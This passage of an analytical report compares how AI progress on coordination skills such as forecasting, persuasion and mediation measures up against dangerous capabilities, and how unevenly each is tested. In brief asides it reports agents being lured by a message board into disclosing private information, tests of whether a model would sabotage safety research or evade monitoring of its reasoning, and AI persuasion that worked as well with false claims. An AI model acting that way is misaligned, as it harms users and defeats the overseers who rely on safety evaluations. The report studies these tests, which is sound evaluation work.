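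The comparison also depends on whether the human experts work alone or together. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone, which may have made their forecasts worse than a collaborating team's. But the benchmark uses the median of their forecasts, so AI may have matched a typical superforecaster earlier. It might still be behind a well-organised team that had time to confer.

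Time limits can favour either side. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, when they could have seen fresher news. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

Pay affects how hard people try. The Habermas Machine's human rivals and the players in the chip-trading game were paid by results. But if an AI outperformed people who had little reason to prepare, that would be weak evidence about how AI compares with a diplomat who has spent months on a negotiation.

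The difficulty of the questions also affects when a model appears to pass the experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model can beat the median expert with a score of 31%, even though the experts answered questions matched to their own fields. On an easier test, the same model and the experts might both score 95% and appear equal.

### Could hours of human work be a common unit?

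Time horizons seem to offer a common unit, since people spend time on every kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the idea on nine benchmarks. Where results for individual tasks or difficulty levels were available, METR fitted curves like those in its software research. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length at the rate typical of METR's own tasks. On those tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's.

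By early 2025, software, mathematics and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were about 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Closing a 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years to close.

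Two skills can therefore be equally far behind when the gap is measured in hours but very different when it is measured in years. The choice of task within a field can matter just as much. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that people completed about 73% of one set of simple computer tasks, in a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI completed a little over 40%. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

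None of METR's nine benchmarks measures negotiation, mediation or forecasting, and its method may not suit these skills. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but METR found that the length of a video hardly affected AI's success at answering questions about it. A forecast for five years ahead may take no more work than one for next month, yet be much harder to get right. A negotiation can also take a long time for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, such as a legislature being in recess.

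METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. Software tasks are cheaper to run and score than diplomacy tasks. Ranking skills by time horizon would probably favour those that computers can score, whichever group they belong to.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is hard to assign to either group. A mediator may need to persuade both sides to accept a fair compromise, while a propagandist may persuade voters to believe something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) measured persuasion more thoroughly than researchers have measured most of the other abilities.

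In the main experiments, people in the UK rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner, either an AI or a person, tried to persuade them. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
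| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, comparing debaters and AI within the same experiments. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average, so the result doesn't depend on comparing the AI with an average person.

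The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limit, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted result, in which the AI surpasses people, is the better guide to its effects, since a campaign would have no reason to slow it down.

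Another experiment tested whether persuasion changed behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment. The study covered only text conversations between strangers, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

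In the table of crossings, persuasion would have a 2026 date for both trained people and leading specialists. The date for ordinary people would probably be earlier, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite previous studies suggesting that AI could match or beat online crowd workers. Coordination skills and dangerous capabilities now have one crossing each against leading specialists, so whichever group included persuasion would lead by two to one.

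The persuasion experiments fit neither group well. The AI tried to move people towards a position chosen in advance and did not have to find terms that suited both sides. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A skill that works equally well with false claims could help to sell a bad agreement as easily as a good one. Persuasion is best left out of both counts until someone tests whether it helps people with opposing interests reach agreements that they still support after checking the facts.

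## How much testing each side receives

Dangerous capabilities might look further advanced than coordination skills partly because developers and governments test them more often and more thoroughly. A record can show that AI has matched human experts at a skill only if somebody has tested it, and negotiation, mediation and strategic judgment get much less testing. Forecasting is the main exception, with better human comparisons than most dangerous capabilities have.

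### Counting the research on foreign policy

Pozniak and Sania tried to measure how much public research evaluates AI for use in foreign policy. They merged three overlapping collections of papers, which covered AI in general, AI governance and safety, and subjects close to foreign policy. This gave them 79,954 records dated between January 2018 and 22 April 2026.

Software searched the titles and abstracts for terms related to AI, to evaluation or governance, and to foreign policy or similar subjects. GPT-5.5 then labelled 870 of the likely candidates, along with 500 records the software had rejected. Pozniak and Sania checked the most important labels by hand and kept 12 papers, or 0.015% of the records. Five of these evaluate AI on real foreign-policy or military questions, such as territorial disputes. The other seven use games, and six of those seven use Diplomacy.

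Before the check by hand, GPT-5.5 had accepted 413 records as relevant in a broader sense.

| Subject | Records |
|---|---|
| Cyber or information operations | 310 |
| Negotiation in general | 85 |
| Foreign policy, directly or through a game | 14 |
| Geopolitics of AI governance | 4 |

In Pozniak and Sania's screen, papers on cyber and information operations outnumber all others by three to one, but this isn't the ratio of danger tests to coordination tests. The few cyber and information operations papers they name are about defense, and some describe tools for detecting forged faces and propaganda networks. The screen also had no category for biology or forecasting.

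The figure of 12 is probably too low. All 12 papers appeared at academic conferences. The list omits the original Cicero paper, which appeared in a journal, and the CFPD-Benchmark, although Pozniak and Sania cite both. An abstract may also not mention a foreign-policy test that is only part of the paper.

The sample of 500 rejected records contained no missed foreign-policy papers, but the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean more than 400 missed papers among the roughly 79,000 rejected records. Even then, foreign policy would make up only about half a percent of the literature. The conclusion that researchers have neglected it is therefore much more reliable than the exact count, at least for public research, though governments may have classified tests.

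### What developers and governments choose to test

Developers publish a *system card* with a major model to report how they tested it and what they found. The table below shows how much of two 2026 cards covers each group of abilities. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the table counts every named, automated test in the capabilities assessment, including two that OpenAI is retiring, but leaves out tests by outside organisations and tests of how the model behaves. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 card, it counts the types of risk with their own heading in the conclusions about whether to release the model.

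| System card | Unit counted | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy and AI research | Coordination skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Headings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros arise partly because the count covers only the parts of the system cards meant for deciding which safeguards a model needs. But system cards can cover useful abilities too. For example, OpenAI also reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on four versions of HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

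OpenAI tested how its agents deal with other agents, but only as a behaviour to prevent. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board that encouraged it to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed its instructions. The test didn't measure whether two agents could negotiate a good agreement for the people they represent.

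Anthropic's priorities are similar in its later cards. Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and tested its cyber skills separately. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported four cyber evaluations in detail, although it had not optimised the model for cyber.

Government institutes have mostly made the same choice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced much of the public evidence on dangerous capabilities through its tests of cyber, biology and self-replication. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack outside software projects during a cyber exercise, whether it would sabotage safety research, and how easily people could monitor its reasoning.

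The European Union's code of practice also focuses on danger. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its text, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks that developers must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
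- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The code also lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the abilities that could create risk. A developer following the code might therefore test forecasting, but as a possible danger.

Some dangerous capabilities also receive less attention than others. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argued that no company's framework at the time fully covered all four risks. For example, Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

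Research on persuasion suggests that whether people regard a skill as a risk affects how much it is tested. Persuasion is a social skill, like mediation, but it is also closely related to the fourth risk in the code. Researchers have tested AI persuasion against world-champion debaters, but no public study of AI negotiation or mediation has used human opponents of that calibre.

### Access and effort

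The EU code sets a high standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers should have a relevant PhD, three years' experience or an equivalent record. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs, and engineers to fix problems that could lower the score. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It also requires testers to try at least as hard as a likely attacker would to draw out the model's full capabilities.

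Some tests of GPT-6 Astra came close to this. SecureBio had access before release, including to a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's experts let the model use up to 64 subagents when they tested whether it could attack a browser. The model produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

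Other testers had much less time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because of the short testing period. AISI also reported that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis.

Researchers who study coordination skills often use cheaper models, as in SoCRATES and the house-sale study by Shah and colleagues. In forecasting, however, developers such as xAI and Cassi have a reason to get the best performance they can.

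Testers of dangerous capabilities also correct for refusals, and this correction can decide whether a model appears to beat experts. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or incomplete safe answer as correct.

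With one attempt per question, those figures would mean 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. In its own tests, SecureBio instead excludes the questions a model refuses, which would give 38/44, or 86%. The model scores above the experts with either correction, but below them without one. Some correction makes sense because a refusal does not show ignorance, but counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score the model could have achieved. Bargaining and mediation studies do not usually make such generous assumptions.

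### How old the models are when results appear

The next table gives the time from a model's public release to the publication of its result, for three studies of each group.

| Study | Model | Released | Result published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's biology tests | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | September 2026 | None |
| AISI's "Zero Energy" | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months |
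| Laboratory trial with novices | Several | By August 2025 | 2026 | Over 4 months |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | o3 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| ForecastBench | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| CFPD-Benchmark | GPT-4o | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |

Six studies can't establish a general pattern, especially since they weren't chosen at random. The type of test also affects the delay. A laboratory trial takes months whichever model it uses, and forecasts can't be scored until the events happen. But SecureBio could publish on the day of release only because OpenAI had given it early access, which studies of coordination skills rarely get.

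At the rate the best models were improving on ForecastBench, an eight-month delay was equivalent to about 0.011 points of progress, or roughly half of GPT-4.5's gap to the superforecasters. A reader who took the October result as the current state of AI could therefore have thought AI was about twice as far behind the superforecasters as it was.

### Why the imbalance exists

The difference in potential harm is the best reason to test dangerous capabilities first and to spend more on testing them. Many people could die if testers overlook a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, whereas if they overlook its skill at mediation, people usually just start using that skill later.

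Testing coordination skills can be cheap, which weakens the case for ignoring them. A small model can play a game of Diplomacy for about a dollar, while a typical successful run in "Zero Energy" cost well over $100. If coordination skills can reduce the danger from advanced AI, discovering them late also harms safety.

The legal requirements in the EU code did not create the imbalance in testing, though they may keep it in place by specifying which risks developers should assess. AISI began testing cyber skills in 2023 and OpenAI published its study of biological attack planning in January 2024, both before the code appeared in 2025.

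Ease of scoring explains more about which coordination skills researchers test. Forecasts and bargaining exercises are much easier to score than strategic judgment. The best data on diplomacy would also come from real negotiations, and Pozniak and Sania point out that states are least willing to disclose those. But researchers sometimes test dangerous capabilities even when doing so is difficult. Active Site ran its eight-week laboratory trial because the question seemed important enough to justify the effort.

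Commercial firms also test some useful skills. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who praises the model's performance in Harvey's early tests of complex legal work. Another customer reports progress on its "trading intuition evaluations". These endorsements show that private testing happens, but they include no scores or human baselines. Companies also have most reason to test skills they can sell, such as forecasting and routine purchasing. Few customers will pay for a test of whether AI can mediate between two hostile governments.

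Forecasting is a coordination skill with an excellent public record of testing, though no safety rule requires one. Its questions have clear answers, AI systems regularly compete against skilled human forecasters, and companies want to prove that their products work. The human comparisons are better than those for autonomy, where only a few tests have compared AI agents with AI researchers.

### How the imbalance biases the comparison

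Forecasting is also the only coordination skill in which AI has probably matched leading specialists. AI may be equally good at the other skills, but nobody has tested them properly. Or AI may really be better at forecasting, because developers can use forecasting scores to improve their systems. The existing data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. More testing of negotiation might likewise help developers improve AI's skill, as well as provide better evidence of it.

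Too few tests can make coordination skills look weaker than they are, because nobody can date a crossing until someone runs the comparison. Small models, simple scaffolds and long delays lower the measured results further, so crossing dates probably make dangerous capabilities look stronger relative to coordination skills than they are.

Too few tests can also hide weaknesses. Many studies of coordination skills compare the AI with amateurs, in cooperative settings with low stakes, and few researchers try hard to make the AI fail. An AI negotiator that does well in a classroom exercise might give away confidential information to a skilled opponent. An AI mediator might write statements that all the participants approve but don't follow.

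Further testing can lower an estimate of what AI can do. In biology, models' high scores on written virology questions might have suggested that they would greatly help novices in a laboratory, but the 2025 trial found no clear benefit. AI's success at drafting statements could likewise be a poor guide to how well it would settle serious disputes.

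## Signs that would show which side is ahead

No available measurement reliably shows whether dangerous capabilities are pulling ahead of coordination skills early enough for governments and companies to respond. Anyone can calculate two of the five plausible measures today, but both would have been unreliable between 2024 and 2026. Nobody has collected enough data to use the other three.

### What a leading indicator must do

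A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes before the outcome it is meant to predict. Here, that outcome is someone gaining the means to cause a catastrophe before governments and companies have coordination tools they trust and use.

A useful indicator has to change early enough to guide decisions. A treaty that has held for ten years is good evidence of coordination, but it comes too late for that. Testers also have to be able to repeat the measurement in the same way, because a single reading can't show a change. Developers shouldn't be able to raise the score without improving the skill. Finally, at least one possible result has to change a decision. Suppose a foundation would move its money from forecasting tools to negotiation tools only if negotiation were at least a year behind. An indicator that could be wrong by two years wouldn't help it decide.

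*Conditional trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to measure something close to this last condition. Eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts that showed how much the answer to each question would tell them about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Questions from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The sample is small, and an answer can change people's minds without making them more accurate. Still, the result suggests that it helps to ask experts what would change their minds before choosing what to measure.

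Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that the British government has set its departments a similar exercise, in which they work out what they would need to monitor to know which future they were moving towards.

### Crossing dates and rates of improvement

The gap between crossing dates is the easiest candidate sign to calculate, because the table of crossings already gives dates for most of the eight records. But only biology and forecasting have a crossing date measured against leading specialists, and the gap can't be updated until someone tests AI against top negotiators and mediators. If AI beat veteran mediators in the first such contest, in 2027, mediation would appear to trail virology by two years, even if a 2025 model could have won the same contest.

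Rates of improvement could give an earlier warning, because they can change before AI reaches human level at any task. Forecasting scores and the time horizons for software and cyber tasks already show some of these rates. To measure them for bargaining and mediation, researchers would need to repeat the same test on each new model. They would also need a common unit to compare progress in coordination skills with progress in dangerous capabilities.

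Even a regularly updated score can mislead if readers compare figures from different months. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, yet their published Brier Index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026. Dominus traced the fall to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and that average had risen by 36.9%. Someone who compared the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would have thought people were well ahead, but the superforecasters' August score was 75.6, a point below Cassi's.

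Short trends are also unreliable. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists results for the four Metaculus seasons to mid-2025, and a straight line through the bots' scores relative to professionals falls by about 3.5 points a season. Extended to early 2026, that line would have put the bots about 30 points behind, but in spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25.

### Conditional policy forecasts

Predicting a policy's effects is closer to what a negotiator needs to do than ordinary forecasting is. When the Forecasting Research Institute last tested this skill, AI did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A proper benchmark is still in preparation.

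The first version of ForecastBench collected some of the necessary data. As Karger and colleagues describe, half of its 1,000 questions for AI models paired two events and asked for the probability of every combination. For a treaty and a border clash, a model might answer:

| | Clash | No clash |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 2% | 18% |
| No treaty | 16% | 64% |

These answers imply a 10% chance of a clash if there is a treaty (2/20) and a 20% chance if there isn't (16/80). The superforecasters answered none of the paired questions, because their time was expensive, so this part of the benchmark had no expert baseline.

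A good Brier score on such questions could also be misleading. If the probabilities in the table are correct, a forecaster who ignores the treaty and always gives the clash an 18% chance can expect a score of 0.148. One who knows both conditional probabilities exactly can expect 0.146, which is barely better, even though only this forecaster knows that the risk is twice as high without a treaty. A useful test would have to score the difference between a forecaster's estimates with and without the treaty, which is hard because only one of the two cases will happen.

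Policy questions also rarely have a market price to use as a guide. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 on the Brier Index when given the price but only 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

Companies are selling forecasting products before there is enough evidence that they work. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one function for conditional forecasts and another for the effects of a customer's own choices. Testers could check whether the second function predicts those effects better than the first.

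### Agreements and adoption

The most direct sign of success would be a growing number of agreements that opposing sides reached with AI help and kept. No public body counts them. Counting them would require the parties to disclose their use of AI, and someone would have to check years later whether they had kept the terms. The results would also have to be compared with similar disputes settled without AI, because a high success rate would mean little if people used AI mainly in small disputes that would have settled anyway.

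Agreements like these would also be slow to appear. An earlier sign would be two rivals agreeing to use the same AI tool, or to let a mediator use one, since each would agree only if it expected to benefit.

The time between an AI capability appearing and governments adopting it would show whether institutions can keep up. So far there are only scattered announcements, and no record of when a tool moved from a trial to routine use. A short or negative delay could also be a bad sign, because governments may adopt a tool before any test has shown that it works. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that policymakers want AI tools for quickly finding out what previous governments tried and why it failed. It warns that where data is fragmented and expertise is isolated, such tools could speed up the wrong decisions.

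### Three cases of early use

*Strategic Headwinds* describes a simulator that the American think tank CSIS built for a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine. With AI's help, researchers found 20 possible provisions on territory, security, the economy and justice in peace proposals published since January 2024. They then surveyed policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. They used the answers to score, from 0 to 10, how well each provision satisfies Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and how willing each party is to compromise on it.

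Users assemble a draft, and the simulator shows whether any party would probably be dissatisfied enough to abandon the talks. It can also suggest provisions to swap. Its estimate of Russia's limits can be no more accurate than the experts' guesses, and Russia has reasons to mislead the experts.

AI has a larger role in press accounts. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying The Economist, reports that the project drew on 374 past peace agreements, that the US National Security Council took part, and that a model generates the draft. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* emphasises using AI to find and summarise relevant documents. These accounts may describe different parts or versions of the project. None shows that negotiators used the simulator's output in a real proposal.

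There is even less evidence about Mantic, the British forecasting company. Hürriyet Daily News reports only that Mantic has worked for the British government, without saying what it did or whether the work changed any decision. In the same article, a co-founder of Preseen, a Mantic competitor, says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers because they can act fast when they expect to make money.

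Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, said at a Moscow conference on 27 November 2026 that AI certainly helps people prepare for negotiations. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he described asking a model for a draft agreement and then asking how the draft could "better reflect Russia's stance" and address Russia's concerns.

It is unclear whether he was describing his own work. РБК-Україна's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* treats the remark as an admission that he uses AI to prepare for talks with Ukraine. Gândul, a Romanian news site, notes that he spoke generally and did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with the United States about the war. Another round of negotiations was still being arranged at the time, so there was no agreement to examine.

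### Why one-sided use is weak evidence

Suppose a deal would create 100 units of value, which two governments would normally split evenly. If one uses AI to prepare better arguments and gets 60, the total is still 100, so the governments have not become better at coordinating. If the other then uses an equally good system, the split may return to 50 each. But if the other would rather walk away than accept less than 45, the first government's better preparation could destroy the deal.

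*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes a more hopeful version of this argument. It predicts that gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out when both sides make them, while gains in cooperative skill will add up. It also raises the question of whether the benefits depend on how evenly power and skill are distributed. The cancelling does depend on this, because a government whose rival has no comparable system keeps its advantage.

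One-sided use of AI can still help both parties. A model asked to address Russia's concerns might find a term that matters a great deal to Moscow and that Kyiv could concede with little loss. It might equally produce a more persuasive case for a demand that Kyiv can't accept. A 28-point American plan from a year earlier illustrates this risk, whether or not AI had any part in it. Gândul reports that the plan, which Reuters said was based on a Russian document, angered Ukrainian and European leaders because it favoured Moscow's demands.

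Dmitriev's statement is good evidence that a senior negotiator sees AI as useful, but it is almost no evidence that AI makes agreement more likely. The CSIS simulator partly shares this limitation because, although it models all four parties, UNIAN says it is meant to support Western diplomats.

### What the evidence of 2024 would have predicted

One way to judge the five candidate signs is to apply each one to only what was public at the end of 2024 and see which side appears ahead.

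| Candidate | Public by the end of 2024 | Implied forecast for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between crossing dates | AI had beaten trained people at Diplomacy, drafting group statements and short AI research tasks | Coordination skills stay ahead | AI passed virologists in 2025 and probably matched superforecasters in 2026 |
| Rates of improvement | One round of ForecastBench and no published series of time horizons | None that was reliable | Rapid progress in both groups |
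| Conditional policy forecasts | No comparison with experts | None | Experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters |
| Agreements accepted and kept | No public count | None | Still no public count |
| Time to adoption | No systematic record | None | A few reported uses, mostly without dates or results |

The gap between crossing dates was a clear but misleading sign of which side was ahead. Two coordination skills had a public crossing, compared with only one dangerous capability. AI had already passed biologists with PhDs on written questions, but the UK AI Security Institute did not publish the report giving the date until December 2025. The public studies of biological planning from January 2024 had found little or no effect. Publication delays therefore made coordination skills look further ahead than they were, whereas slow testing of those skills usually makes them look further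 behind.

In ForecastBench's 2024 round, the best AI models forecast less accurately than superforecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces another forecasting benchmark, gives the Brier scores from that round, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the public about 0.121, and the best models about 0.122 with access to market forecasts or 0.136 without. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25.

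A line through those two results shows an improvement of 0.128 in about a year, with only 0.026 left to close. That pace implied parity with superforecasters by autumn 2024, nearly two years too early. The projection was wrong because the results came from different sets of questions and could not establish a trend. They showed only that superforecasters were clearly ahead.

This single backtest from one starting date can't show that these candidates always fail. Crossing dates may become more useful as testers add stronger human baselines. But three of the five candidates could not be used to make a prediction because nobody had the data, and most of that data is still missing two years later.

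### An index with a missing component

A single number combining all the records, such as the average score for coordination skills minus the average for dangerous capabilities, would not reliably show which side is ahead. Even its sign would be uncertain, because there is no good test of strategic judgment.

Suppose every record had a score from 0 to 100 on some agreed scale. AI scores 80 on forecasting, 70 on bargaining and 60 on mediation, an average of 70. It scores 60 on autonomy, 65 on cyber and 70 on biology, an average of 65. Without strategic judgment, the index is 70 − 65 = +5, and coordination appears to be ahead. If the unknown score for strategic judgment is s, then

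index = (80 + 70 + 60 + s)/4 − 65 = s/4 − 12.5

| Strategic judgment (s) | Index | Side that appears ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −5 | Dangerous capabilities |
| 50 | 0 | Neither |
| 70 | +5 | Coordination skills |
| 90 | +10 | Coordination skills |

Leaving out the unknown component therefore amounts to assuming that AI scores 70 on it, the same as on the other three. There is no good reason to assume that. In Payne's nuclear games, two models with similar forecasting accuracy had opposite results when there was no deadline.

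The result is a range from −12.5 to +12.5. More precise measurements of forecasting or biology would hardly narrow it. If strategic judgment counted for half of the coordination score instead of a quarter, the range would be −30 to +20. That weighting is reasonable if good forecasts do not help a leader who chooses badly.

### Better ways to measure

**Scored subtasks.** Pozniak and Sania propose writing a "task card" for each part of a foreign ministry's work. For detecting escalation, the card would specify the scenario, the signals, how they might be distorted, and when the system should be uncertain. It would also separate what software can score from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. Where possible, testers would compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If officials do worse with the model than without it, they may be relying on it too much.

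Repeating these tests would give a partial score for strategic judgment, though the score would depend on which subtasks a ministry chose and how it weighted them.

*ForecastBench-Sim* replays a strategy game with one decision changed, which shows the true effect of that decision. Games are easier to predict than diplomacy, so a system's raw scores would not carry over from one to the other. But Astral Codex Ten suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both. If so, a game could show how much to discount a system's real-world record when a minister asks it about a policy. Nobody has tested whether the drop is similar, and it may not be where rivals hide their intentions.

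Simulations could also be useful to mediators. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It recommends evaluations designed for mediation and a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. Trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation were central concerns at the workshop, and a test that scored only the final terms would miss them.

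**Paired tests.** Pairing removes differences unrelated to what is being measured. ForecastBench already runs its baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the market price and once without, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out and the difference in scores shows the effect of the price.

Testers could compare coordination skills with dangerous capabilities by giving the same version of a model two tests in the same month, such as a negotiation and a set of virology problems, with similar budgets and equally careful scaffolds. They would compare the model with human negotiators and virologists chosen by similar standards, and record the share of each group that it outscored.

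| | Negotiators outscored | Virologists outscored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Newer model | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

In this invented example, negotiation is catching up. Each model took both tests, so neither the model's age nor different publication delays can explain the result. The human groups might still differ in strength, but if every model is compared with the same people's scores, that difference affects the size of the gap more than whether it is growing or shrinking. The method stops working once a model outscores nearly everyone on either test, and the human scores would need updating as people get better tools.

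The coordination test also has to reward skills that promote cooperation among all the players. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) proposes that playing well should depend more on these skills than on others. A test that rewards betrayal, or collusion against a third party, would not meet this condition. The Cooperative AI Foundation has called for research into how far it is possible to develop beneficial cooperative skills ahead of harmful ones.

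Of these proposals, paired tests most directly address the order in which capabilities emerge, and testers could start with existing exercises. Subtasks and replayable worlds would take longer but are more likely to help explain strategic judgment.

### The case against relying on an index

Averaging could hide a serious danger even in an index with no missing component. Scores of 60, 65 and 70 for the three dangerous capabilities have the same average as 40, 60 and 95, but the second set may be far more alarming because one very advanced capability could be enough for a catastrophe. Good AI mediation doesn't offset such a capability if nobody uses the mediator in time.

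Publishing an index would also change what developers do. Forethought recommends creating benchmarks for negotiation tools partly because developers will try to score well on them. That is a good way to speed up progress on a neglected skill, but it makes the score less trustworthy as an independent measurement. Testers could keep some exercises secret, though outsiders would then find it harder to check the results.

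Some critics object to benchmarking foreign policy at all, because a score can make a contested political choice look like a technical one. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge this problem and the risk that better tests could improve systems used for coercion or deception. They propose testing limited tasks under human supervision and controlling access to the most sensitive results. This reduces the risk, but it means giving up a single score for diplomatic skill, which a combined index would need.

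It is also hard to name a decision that should depend on the index. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, its developer needs safeguards however good AI mediators are. A foreign ministry choosing a forecasting system needs to know how accurate the system is on the ministry's own questions, not whether forecasting is ahead of cyber capability. An index might help a foundation divide its money between the two groups, but the separate scores would be more useful because they would show which skill was behind.
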